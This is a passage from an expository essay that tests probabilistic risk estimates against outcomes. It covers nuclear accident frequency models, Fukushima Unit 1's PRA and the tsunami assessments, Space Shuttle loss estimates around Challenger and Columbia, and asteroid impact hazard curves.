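Estimates of accident frequency depend more on how fast the risk is assumed to have fallen than on which accidents are counted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to the same ten accidents. In two of them the frequency is constant, and Fukushima raised the estimate by only 8 per cent, to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. In another it declines steadily, and Fukushima more than tripled the estimate, but only to 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the model they prefer, recent accidents weigh more than old ones, and the estimate rose from 4 × 10⁻⁵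 to 2 × 10⁻³. For 433 reactors, this implied 0.84 expected meltdowns in the following year. There were none, but that outcome had a 43 per cent chance under the model, so it is weak evidence against the model. The estimates for 2011 differ by a factor of about 60, and ten accidents are too few to choose between them.

### Raju's test

Raju wanted to know whether the industry's figures for new reactors could be right. Manufacturers and operators had claimed core damage frequencies of 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the French EPR, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. Raju's calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of the frequency λ as equally likely before any evidence. After n accidents in T reactor-years, Bayes' theorem gives the probability density

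P(λ | n) = T (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

The probability that the true frequency is no higher than a claimed value λ₀ is the area under this curve from zero to λ₀. When λ₀T is small, this is approximately

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For Kudankulam, λ₀T is 10⁻⁷ × 15,247, or about 0.0015. With six accidents (Raju's eight, but with Fukushima counted once) the probability is 4 × 10⁻²⁴, and with eight it is 10⁻³¹. The uniform prior favours high frequencies, but a prior that spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude would still give only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for six accidents. The probabilities are this small because the claimed frequency is so low. For a claim of 10⁻⁴ and three accidents, Raju's method gives 7 per cent.

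The accidents happened at older reactors, but the claimed frequencies are for the EPR and the AP1000, neither of which had yet operated when Raju wrote. Taken literally, the calculation refutes only the idea, which nobody holds, that every reactor ever built had an accident frequency of 10⁻⁷.

To allow for improvements in safety, Raju repeats the calculation with an accident frequency that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability that the EPR's figure is right rises to 10⁻¹¹, which is still negligible. But in this second calculation Raju caps the total improvement since the first commercial reactors at a factor of 50. The EPR's claimed frequency is more than 700 times lower than Raju's average for past reactors, so the cap comes close to assuming the conclusion. A smooth curve for the whole fleet is also a poor guide to a new design, which could be much better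 or worse than the designs before it.

A fairer test compares a calculated frequency with the later record of the machine it describes. In an aviation example that Raju mentions, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries of its new 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours, when the estimate implied 0.005 such events. The case shows that a very low estimate for a new design can pass certification and be badly wrong, though it is not evidence about the EPR.

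Raju also points to the manufacturers' behaviour. If the chance of an accident were 10⁻⁷ a year, insuring a Kudankulam reactor for the full liability under Indian law, about 25 billion rupees, should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. Yet foreign suppliers were reluctant to accept even part of that liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the legal limit, so their reluctance is only weak evidence of how likely they thought an accident was.

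### Learning from near misses

Accidents are so rare that analysts can learn more from accident precursors, the events that would have become accidents if further failures had followed. The NRC has a programme for this. For each event, its analysts take what went wrong as given and use a PRA to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. This is the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP. They then add up the values for all the events in T reactor-years:

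core damage frequency ≈ (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + … + CCDPₖ) / T

The same invented plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and then has a 0.00108 chance of losing both diesel generators. A hundred such plants would lose outside power about 50 times in ten years. Adding the chance of an accident on each occasion gives 50 × 0.00108, or 0.054. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives one accident in 18,500 reactor-years, the same answer as the event tree. If one generator had already been dismantled for repair on five of those occasions, each of the five would contribute 0.01, the chance that the remaining generator fails. The total would rise to 0.099, nearly doubling the estimated frequency. The operating record then shows a maintenance problem that the original tree left out, even though no core has melted.

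Wheatley and colleagues found that the frequency in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to changes the NRC demanded and lessons the industry learned. They cite an NRC estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ for 1969 to 1979, or about one in 430 reactor-years. This is 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure and implies roughly one meltdown in the 500 reactor-years before the accident. The match with the accident is partly circular if the estimate includes Three Mile Island, because the NRC assigned it a conditional probability of one. Wheatley and colleagues object that this overcounts, since the relief valve might well have closed. But even without that accident, their figures imply about one in 1,000 reactor-years before 1980. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate was therefore probably too low by considerably more than the factor of four that its defenders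 at Science Applications, Inc. had allowed.

Since 1980 the American average has been about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the recent level is lower. Modern PRAs for American plants give similar values. This agreement is the best evidence that the PRAs are roughly right, but it is not independent, because the conditional probabilities also come from PRA models. Estimates for other countries are cruder, because Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities.

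Precursors also offer a way to measure completeness. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC staff paper reporting that the agency's PRA models had failed to capture 30 per cent of the American precursors of more than negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. This figure provides evidence for estimating Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category besides the absence of unlisted accidents. If the missing events were of average severity, a PRA that left them out would underestimate the risk by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). The error would be much larger if they included the rare events that do most of the harm.

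*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes since 1946. After Three Mile Island the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but rare, very expensive accidents came to dominate total damage, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of all the damage. The paper's model gave an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None had happened by 2025, which is not surprising at even odds.

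### The risk calculated for Fukushima Unit 1

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 cut off the outside power supply to Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami that followed flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators, according to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015). Three of the plant's six reactors melted down.

Four months earlier the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had issued a safety review of Unit 1 with a calculated core damage frequency of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in 26 million years. Unlike the figures that Raju attacked, this one was for a reactor that then melted down. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) shows how TEPCO arrived at it. The PRA covered only faults that began inside the plant's own systems, and left out fires, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis. It treated each reactor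 alone, so a unit that lost power could draw it from its neighbour. It also assumed a 95 per cent chance that outside power would return within half an hour. On these assumptions, which the tsunami invalidated all at once, a total loss of alternating-current power accounted for only 6 per cent of the calculated risk.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette report that PRA specialists answer such cases by saying that the method is sound but analysts have applied it too narrowly. Fukushima supports this view, since an event tree can start with a flood as easily as with a broken pipe. But a PRA that omits floods at a seaside plant does not give the frequency of core damage, although TEPCO reported its result under that name. TEPCO's values were at least a hundred times lower than the world average for similar reactors, which should have prompted questions. According to the IAEA, the confidence produced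 by such low numbers helped persuade people in Japan that the plants were safe.

There had also been a precursor in 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe in the turbine building of Unit 1 at 20 cubic metres an hour and flooded the room of an emergency diesel generator. The batteries and electrical switchgear were on the lower floors too. The IAEA infers from this one event that a flood disabling all of this equipment had a frequency of at least 10⁻³ per reactor-year, some 25,000 times TEPCO's figure, and would probably have led to core damage. The IAEA made this estimate after the 2011 accident, and a leak into one room is much less severe than a flood that disables all the equipment, so 10⁻³ may be much too high. But even a frequency a thousand times lower would have exceeded the combined frequency of everything in the PRA, and an analyst could have worked this out in 1991 without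 knowing anything about tsunamis.

### Three calculations of a larger wave

The Reactor Safety Study judged waves to be a negligible risk at coastal plants because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. At Fukushima, TEPCO allowed for 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres. In 2002 TEPCO used a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, calculated a wave height of 5.7 metres and raised the pumps. An update in 2009 gave 6.1 metres.

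In July 2002, a government earthquake research body published an assessment that allowed for a great earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. The engineers' society left such an earthquake out of its standard method, and most of the later disagreements stem from this difference.

TEPCO first tried a probabilistic calculation and presented the results at a conference in July 2006, in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. The analysts used a logic tree, in which each weighted branch represents a rival assumption about the earthquakes, to derive curves showing how often a wave would exceed a given height. According to the IAEA, the estimated frequency of a wave above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ a year. TEPCO treated this as a trial of the method, not as a measure of the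 plant's real risk. The method for working out how a plant would respond to such a wave was still under development.

If TEPCO had accepted the result, it could have added it to the PRA, since a wave above 10 metres would flood the buildings that housed the electrical equipment. The calculated core damage frequency of Unit 1 would have risen by a factor of 25 to 250, with the tsunami by far the largest contributor. That ranking would have been right, but the total would still have been at most a tenth of the international target of 10⁻⁴, so a manager who looked only at the total could have concluded that the plant was safe enough. The IAEA thinks that a basic tsunami PRA would have given a frequency above the target, because a 2001 study had found that very large tsunamis struck the Sendai plain, north of the plant, every 800 to 1,100 years. TEPCO's own simulation of the last of these, the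 Jōgan tsunami of 869, gave a height of about 9 metres at Fukushima, enough to flood the seawater pumps but not to reach the buildings.

A much higher frequency, one in 400 years, has also circulated by mistake as TEPCO's 2006 result for this plant. The engineer who showed it at a conference in 2012 withdrew it in a retraction signed "Woody", because the figure was for Yamada, on a coast further north where narrow bays amplify tsunamis.

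Also in 2006, a study group of regulators and power companies considered the effects of a flood. It had formed after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which flooded the pump house of a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam, India, where the operators shut the reactor down safely. A paper from August 2006, described in a Kyodo news agency article in The Japan Times, stated that a 14-metre tsunami could send seawater into Fukushima's turbine buildings and knock out the power equipment. It correctly described what happened five years later, but it covered the effects of such a wave and not its likelihood. Tsunehisa Katsumata, then TEPCO's president, later testified that the information had never reached him and that management might have acted on it.

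The third calculation, in 2008, was a single scenario. The government body's assessment assumed an earthquake off Fukushima but gave no detailed model of one, so TEPCO's engineers used the model of an 1896 earthquake further north. The simulated water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, close to the 15.5 metres that the tsunami reached in 2011.

The close match between the simulation and the real tsunami was partly a coincidence. The simulated earthquake was much weaker than the real one, and the simulated wave rose to only 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4, whereas the real wave also came over the front of the site. TEPCO's later studies suggest that waves from several parts of the fault arrived together and reinforced one another, which nobody had foreseen. Still, the scenario was specific enough to be useful, because it showed TEPCO that water could stand several metres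 deep around buildings with generators and switchgear on their lower floors.

### Why TEPCO did not act

TEPCO referred the question to the engineers' society for further study. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* describes both the government assessment and the Jōgan tsunami as having been "under consideration" until March 2011. The company searched for deposits from the Jōgan tsunami and found some north of the plant but none to the south. It set up a working group on protective measures in August 2010 but took no interim precautions against the higher waves.

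The IAEA lists TEPCO's reasons. No one had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. The engineers' method was the national standard, which other power companies also used. The government's disaster council and the local prefectures had also declined to assume an earthquake there, and Japanese seismologists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible in the Japan Trench. The Jōgan tsunami needed more research before anyone could use it in design.

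These excuses had some basis, since the disaster council had considered the same assumption in 2007 and rejected it. But the historical record was too short to support the argument drawn from it. Even a complete record of 400 years without a great earthquake would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only frequencies above one in about 130 years, and safety engineers were supposed to consider events that happen once in 10,000 years. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who specialise in tsunamis, add that the Jōgan tsunami was already known. A 1974 catalogue had listed it as one of the largest in the region and cited 19 earlier studies.

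TEPCO also treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait. Waiting made some sense for a sea wall, which has to be designed for a particular water height. But watertight doors, switchgear on a higher floor or a mobile generator parked uphill would have helped against a wide range of waves, and cost much less. The regulator did not press TEPCO to act. It had no power to impose new requirements on existing plants, and a tsunami review of Fukushima, due by 2016, was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

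Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers should have foreseen the wave. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives, including Katsumata, of professional negligence. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025, holding that the 2002 assessment was not enough to make them recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. In a civil suit by shareholders, however, the Tokyo District Court found the assessment credible in July 2022 and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the accident.

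Foreseeability in this legal sense is a high standard, so a chance of one in 100,000 a year may justify installing a watertight door even if it is far too small to support a conviction.

In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2008 scenario, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for that scenario, and the real wave was larger and came from another direction. One of the four judges dissented. The majority's reasoning is plausible for a wall, but it assumes that TEPCO would have relied on a wall alone.

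A cheaper precaution helped at Tokai, a nuclear plant further down the coast. In 2007 the local prefecture published a tsunami scenario of 5.7 metres, almost a metre above the plant's previous estimate, and the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The wave in 2011 reached 5.4 metres. Tokai lost all its outside power and one of its three diesel generators, but its operators used the other two to shut the reactor down safely.

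## The Space Shuttle: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100

NASA, the US space agency, flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights. This record is easier to use than the one for reactors, because the whole fleet had the same basic design and nobody disputes which flights ended in disaster. NASA's managers, engineers and contractors had also estimated the chance of a loss before either accident.

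### A discouraging estimate from Apollo

NASA experimented with PRA in the 1960s on the Apollo Moon-landing programme. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* recounts that one analysis put the chance of success at less than 5 per cent. NASA's administrator felt that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and ended the work.

The estimate was far too pessimistic, since Apollo lost no astronauts in space. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, trace the error to analysts who entered a cautiously high failure rate for each subsystem instead of their best estimate. These overestimates compound. If a mission needs 100 systems to work and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). An analyst who enters 3 per cent for each system would estimate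 a 5 per cent chance of success (0.97¹⁰⁰).

NASA gave up probabilistic assessment rather than correct its inputs. Its engineers relied instead on a list of critical items, the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The list had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it. The list didn't include probabilities, so a part that almost never failed could rank above several backups that were likely to fail together.

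Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, considers this retreat the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster. He argues that without a risk estimate, designers accepted a vehicle that had no escape system and placed the crew beside the rockets instead of above them. This is plausible, but money also shaped the design, and Jones himself says the programme had to promise cheap launches to survive.

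### Where the two figures came from

NASA could not avoid numbers entirely, because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered space probe, from the shuttle, and someone had to estimate the chance that a launch accident would scatter the plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel boosters, the two large rockets strapped to the shuttle's fuel tank. Such rockets had failed in about one launch in 40. NASA set this record aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that this had no quantitative justification and thought, based on the record, that the chance was about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon confirm that this figure was the opinion of NASA's experts and was not based on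 a formal analysis of the booster.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

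The engineers had more evidence for their figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, because the count included failures caused by mistakes in new designs. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle carried two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was double the rate for a single rocket.

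He made a similar estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Assuming that engineers had fixed most of the causes, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one unexpected failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gives 1 in 500 per engine per mission. For the engines as a whole, an independent consultant estimated the risk at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

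A single booster, the engines and the whole shuttle all had the same estimated probability of failure, 1 in 100,000. These estimates cannot all be right, because the shuttle depended on two boosters as well as the engines, so it was more likely to fail than a single booster. The repetition suggests that nobody had calculated the figure for the whole shuttle.

Feynman's contrast between realistic engineers and deluded managers is a little too simple, because the manufacturer's engineers were optimistic too. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, also reports that Marshall's engineers and managers had studied the booster joints together and concluded that the joints were not hazardous.

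### Twenty-four successful flights

On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of Challenger's right-hand booster. Flame escaped through the joint and reached the fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were almost worthless as evidence for the managers' figure, though they had looked reassuring. The probability of 24 successes in a row is 99.98 per cent if the risk is 1 in 100,000 per flight, 79 per cent if it is 1 in 100, and 8 per cent if it is 1 in 10.

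The condition of the seals was much better evidence. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of those 24 flights, including each of the last ten. These problems were accident precursors, and the NRC's method for reactors applies to them. If one such problem in 100 would have destroyed the shuttle, the risk from the seals alone was 14 × 0.01 ÷ 24, or about 1 in 170 per flight. For that risk to be 1 in 100,000, each problem would need to have had about a 1 in 58,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to claim that. Stan Kaplan, co-author of the risk triplet, later showed that a Bayesian analysis of the shuttle's near misses could have revealed a much higher risk before the accident.

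NASA's officials took the same evidence as a sign of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of the radius of its cross-section. Tests had shown that a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge is supposed to carry its load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, later called this gradual acceptance of warning signs "the normalization of deviance" and found that the people responsible had mostly followed NASA's rules.

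### Estimates after the accident

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that NASA had based its risk judgements almost entirely on opinion, even where test data existed, and recommended that NASA calculate the risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that many at NASA resisted because a full probabilistic risk assessment was expensive and Bayesian probabilities seemed too subjective.

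Two trial studies in the late 1980s found that a small number of items accounted for most of the risk, which NASA's critical items list had not shown. They also identified several important accident sequences that were absent from NASA's earlier analyses, and found that parts outside the most critical category could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the risk. One study examined the auxiliary power units, which run on hydrazine, a toxic and flammable fuel. An extra unit protected against the failure of another but added one more place where the fuel could leak and explode.

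In 1989 the PRA required for Galileo's launch gave a median of 1 in 78 for the chance of a shuttle failure, although it covered only the ascent. The first attempt at a PRA for the whole flight, in 1995, gave a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists a more limited analysis from 1998 at 1 in 234 and later full-scope versions between 1 in 161 and 1 in 90. After Columbia, NASA estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100, and a spokesman attributed the increase in estimated risk to better understanding of the craft (The New York Times, 2005).

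NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and lost one shuttle. A risk of 1 in 78 per mission would mean 1.4 expected losses over that period, and a risk of 1 in 234 would mean 0.5. One loss is unsurprising under either estimate, so the record supports their general size but doesn't show which is more accurate.

In 2011 NASA used its latest PRA to estimate the risk at each past stage of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk fell almost tenfold, from about 1 in 10 on the early flights to about 1 in 90 at the end. A newspaper account reposted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight.

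The risk fell substantially only after accidents, each of which exposed one of its main causes. Flying the shuttle 25 times hardly reduced it, because nobody had dealt with those causes. In the late 1990s the calculated risk rose by about 80 per cent, because NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, and more foam came off and hit the shuttle. The most optimistic PRA dates from about the same time.

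Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which the risk on flight number x is 0.13 × e^(−0.018x). Adding it up over all 135 flights gives the number of losses NASA should have expected:

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| Working engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 24% |
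| Galileo PRA, 1989 | 1 in 78 | 1.7 | 27% |
| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 2011 retrospective (fitted curve) | about 1 in 10, falling to about 1 in 90 | 6.5 | 3% |

The retrospective's estimates fit the number of shuttles lost less well than the engineers' rough figure does. If the estimates are right, NASA was lucky to lose only two, because the chance of two losses or fewer was about 4 per cent. They may also be too high, because analysts who know that a seal and a piece of foam each destroyed a shuttle will tend to rate both dangers as more likely than the flight record alone would suggest. The timing of the first loss doesn't show which figure is closer, because a first loss on the 25th flight has a probability of 0.8 per cent whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. But even if every estimate in the retrospective were three times too high, the early risk would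 still have been about 1 in 30, more than 3,000 times what managers believed.

A good PRA would not have found all of this risk in advance. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time, which implies that the PRA would have put it near 1 in 50. They estimate a ratio of about ten for the first Soviet Soyuz rockets and three for the American Atlas. The ratio was close to one for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. These ratios rest on rough readings of early failures, and the shuttle's depends on the retrospective. Still, they suggest that a PRA of an unfamiliar machine, even one done in good faith, can easily be several times too low. Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for risks that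 analysts have missed or underestimated.

### The heat-shield tiles

NASA commissioned a PRA of the shuttle's heat shield after several missions returned with damaged tiles. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University delivered the report in 1990. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) describes the model.

They divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each. A tile first comes off, either because debris hits it or because its bond is weak. Neighbouring tiles may then follow, leaving a larger bare patch. The heat may burn through the aluminium skin under the patch, with a probability that depends on the patch's size. Finally, the burn-through may disable a system that the shuttle needs to land. For each zone and each size of patch, the chance of losing the shuttle is

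P(first tile lost) × P(patch grows to that size) × P(burn-through, given the size) × P(critical system fails, given burn-through),

and the total is the sum over all zones and sizes. Including the neighbouring tiles avoided the mistake of treating each tile's loss as independent.

Only two tiles had come off in flight by then, and neither loss had damaged the skin, so counting accidents could not have shown which tiles mattered. In the model, the black tiles on the underside accounted for about 10 per cent of the shuttle's total risk, and 15 per cent of these tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tile risk. A tile in that 15 per cent was therefore, on average, about 32 times as risky as one of the others. If the total risk was near 1 in 100 per flight, the tiles contributed about 1 in 1,000.

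The study also considered mistakes by maintenance crews, who sometimes failed to centre a tile in its cavity or let the adhesive dry before pressing the tile down. Either mistake could weaken the bond. Because inspecting every tile equally was slow, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ranked the tiles so that crews could check the riskiest first.

One of the two lost tiles had come off because of a weak bond. Debris, probably insulation from the external fuel tank, had knocked off the other. Engineers connected the debris to the tank only after a chemical analysis of the cavity left by the tile. The Marshall center in Alabama was responsible for the tank and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the tiles, so the people who repaired the damage could not stop the insulation from coming loose.

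Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that the study led Kennedy's managers to do special testing on certain zones of tiles. Kennedy could do this on its own. Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted in 2001 that the two centers still managed the tank and the tiles independently. They used insulation striking the tiles as their example of a danger that an analyst would miss by studying each system separately.

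In January 2003 a piece of foam came off Columbia's tank during launch and struck the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke apart. Paté-Cornell told the magazine that within minutes she had "a pretty good idea about what had happened".

The accident matches the study's sequence, from insulation to a damaged heat shield to a burn-through, but the foam punctured a reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which the study of the black tiles did not cover. Some accounts, including Jones's, place the hole in the tiles, which makes the study look more prescient than it was. The study still deserves considerable credit because it identified the source of the debris 13 years earlier, and keeping foam on the tank would have protected the wing's edge as well as the tiles, although testing the bonds of the riskiest tiles could not have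 saved Columbia.

PRA was most useful to NASA for ranking risks, because it singled out a small share of the tiles and a few critical items from thousands. Its estimates of total risk were about the right size from 1989 on, but by then the shuttle had already had a disaster, and dividing that one loss by the number of flights would have given a figure within a factor of about three of the Galileo estimate. The later estimates were also incomplete. In 2000 a panel that included Paté-Cornell reviewed the PRA NASA was then building and found that it largely omitted astronaut error and that its software could not properly handle common-cause failures. NASA had assigned the orbiter, including the tiles, to a team at Johnson and the external tank to a team at Marshall, with some links between the two models. The teams had followed different rules, so the panel could not directly compare their results.

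## Asteroid impacts: hazard estimates, predicted impacts and exercises

Asteroid impacts are a natural hazard, but their probability is easier to check than that of any other global catastrophe. Craters on the Moon record past impacts, astronomers can use telescopes to count the asteroids that might hit next, and gravity almost entirely determines each asteroid's path. Astronomers use this evidence to estimate how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth and how likely a particular asteroid is to hit on a particular day.

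### The hazard curve

In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison published an estimate in *Nature* of a person's risk of dying in an impact. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, explain the calculation in a companion chapter. Lunar craters give the average frequency of impacts above each energy, which they measure in megatons of TNT. They assume that the atmosphere stops almost everything below 10 megatons. For larger impacts on land they scale up from the explosion over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, which felled about 100,000 hectares of forest. With 0.2 people per hectare of land, an impact of Y megatons kills on average

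N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3) people.

For a million megatons this gives only 20 million deaths. At about half that energy, however, they expected dust in the stratosphere to cool the planet enough to ruin harvests everywhere. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and they put the toll at 1.5 billion. Multiplying frequency by deaths gives the hazard curve, of which these are three points:

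| Impact | Average interval | Deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Tunguska | a few centuries | 14,000 | tens |
| Just large enough for a global catastrophe | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

The risk to each person peaks just above the threshold for a global catastrophe, at about 1 in 2 million a year. Morrison and his co-authors put the lifetime risk, including tsunamis, at about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash.

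Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence is especially strong here, since an average of 3,000 deaths a year doesn't resemble the toll in any actual year. The largest contribution to the total is also the least well supported, because the threshold energy is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction and the 1.5 billion deaths depend on how farms, trade and governments would cope with a failed harvest, which counting asteroids can't test.

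### Finding the asteroids

By the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. They had found fewer than a tenth of all such asteroids about a kilometre wide. According to NASA, a working group under Morrison estimated that about 2,100 Earth-crossing asteroids were larger than a kilometre. Researchers at Yale later lowered the estimate to between 500 and 1,000. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) gives 920, and the population model of Nesvorny (2024) gives 936. The early estimate was therefore about twice the recent ones, a reasonable error given how few of the objects had been observed.

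Finding the asteroids lowered the risk by much more than correcting the count did. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 600,000 to 700,000 years, according to Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth*. Suppose astronomers have found 95 per cent of them and calculated that none of those will hit this century. Only the undiscovered 5 per cent could still do so, and their combined rate is about one impact in 13 million years. The probability of an impact this century would then be a twentieth of what it was, because astronomers would know where most of the asteroids are going, though the long-run frequency of impacts would be unchanged.

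*A new study suggests we're safe from big impacts* (2023) reports that a team led by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz at the University of Colorado Boulder checked nearly 1,000 known asteroids larger than a kilometre and found an impact unlikely within the next thousand years. About 5 per cent of asteroids that size remained undiscovered. That share is hard to estimate because it depends on the small difference between the estimated total and the number already found. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* corrects an earlier error caused by the official catalogue's rounding of each asteroid's brightness to one decimal place. Universe Today reports that this small error had skewed estimates of how many large asteroids were left to find.

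The survey also leaves out most comets. Morrison and his co-authors thought that comets from the outer solar system caused at most a quarter as many impacts as asteroids did. If they caused a quarter as many, the total risk of a large impact has fallen by a factor of about four rather than twenty, and comets now make up more than 80 per cent of what remains. Napier (2015) argues that the danger from giant comets varies so much over 10,000 years or so that a count of today's asteroids underestimates it. As with reactors, the "other" category makes up more of the remaining risk as analysts deal with the dangers on their list.

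### Chelyabinsk and the smaller asteroids

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of 500 kilotons of TNT. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, many through flying glass. According to the 1993 chapter, there was virtually no risk from impacts below an energy 20 times as high. The chapter measured risk in deaths, and nobody died at Chelyabinsk, but city officials might reasonably have wanted an estimate of injuries and damage too.

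Brown, Assink and colleagues, in *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, counted the fireballs of a kiloton or more that American government sensors and low-frequency sound detectors had picked up over about 20 years. For objects 15 to 30 metres wide, the rate was roughly ten times higher than telescope surveys or lunar craters implied. They fitted a curve to the fireballs in which the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons is

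N = 3.31 × E^(−0.68).

This gives an impact at least as large as Chelyabinsk about every 20 years. The telescope surveys implied a 13 per cent chance of such an impact in any 20-year period, or about one every 140 years.

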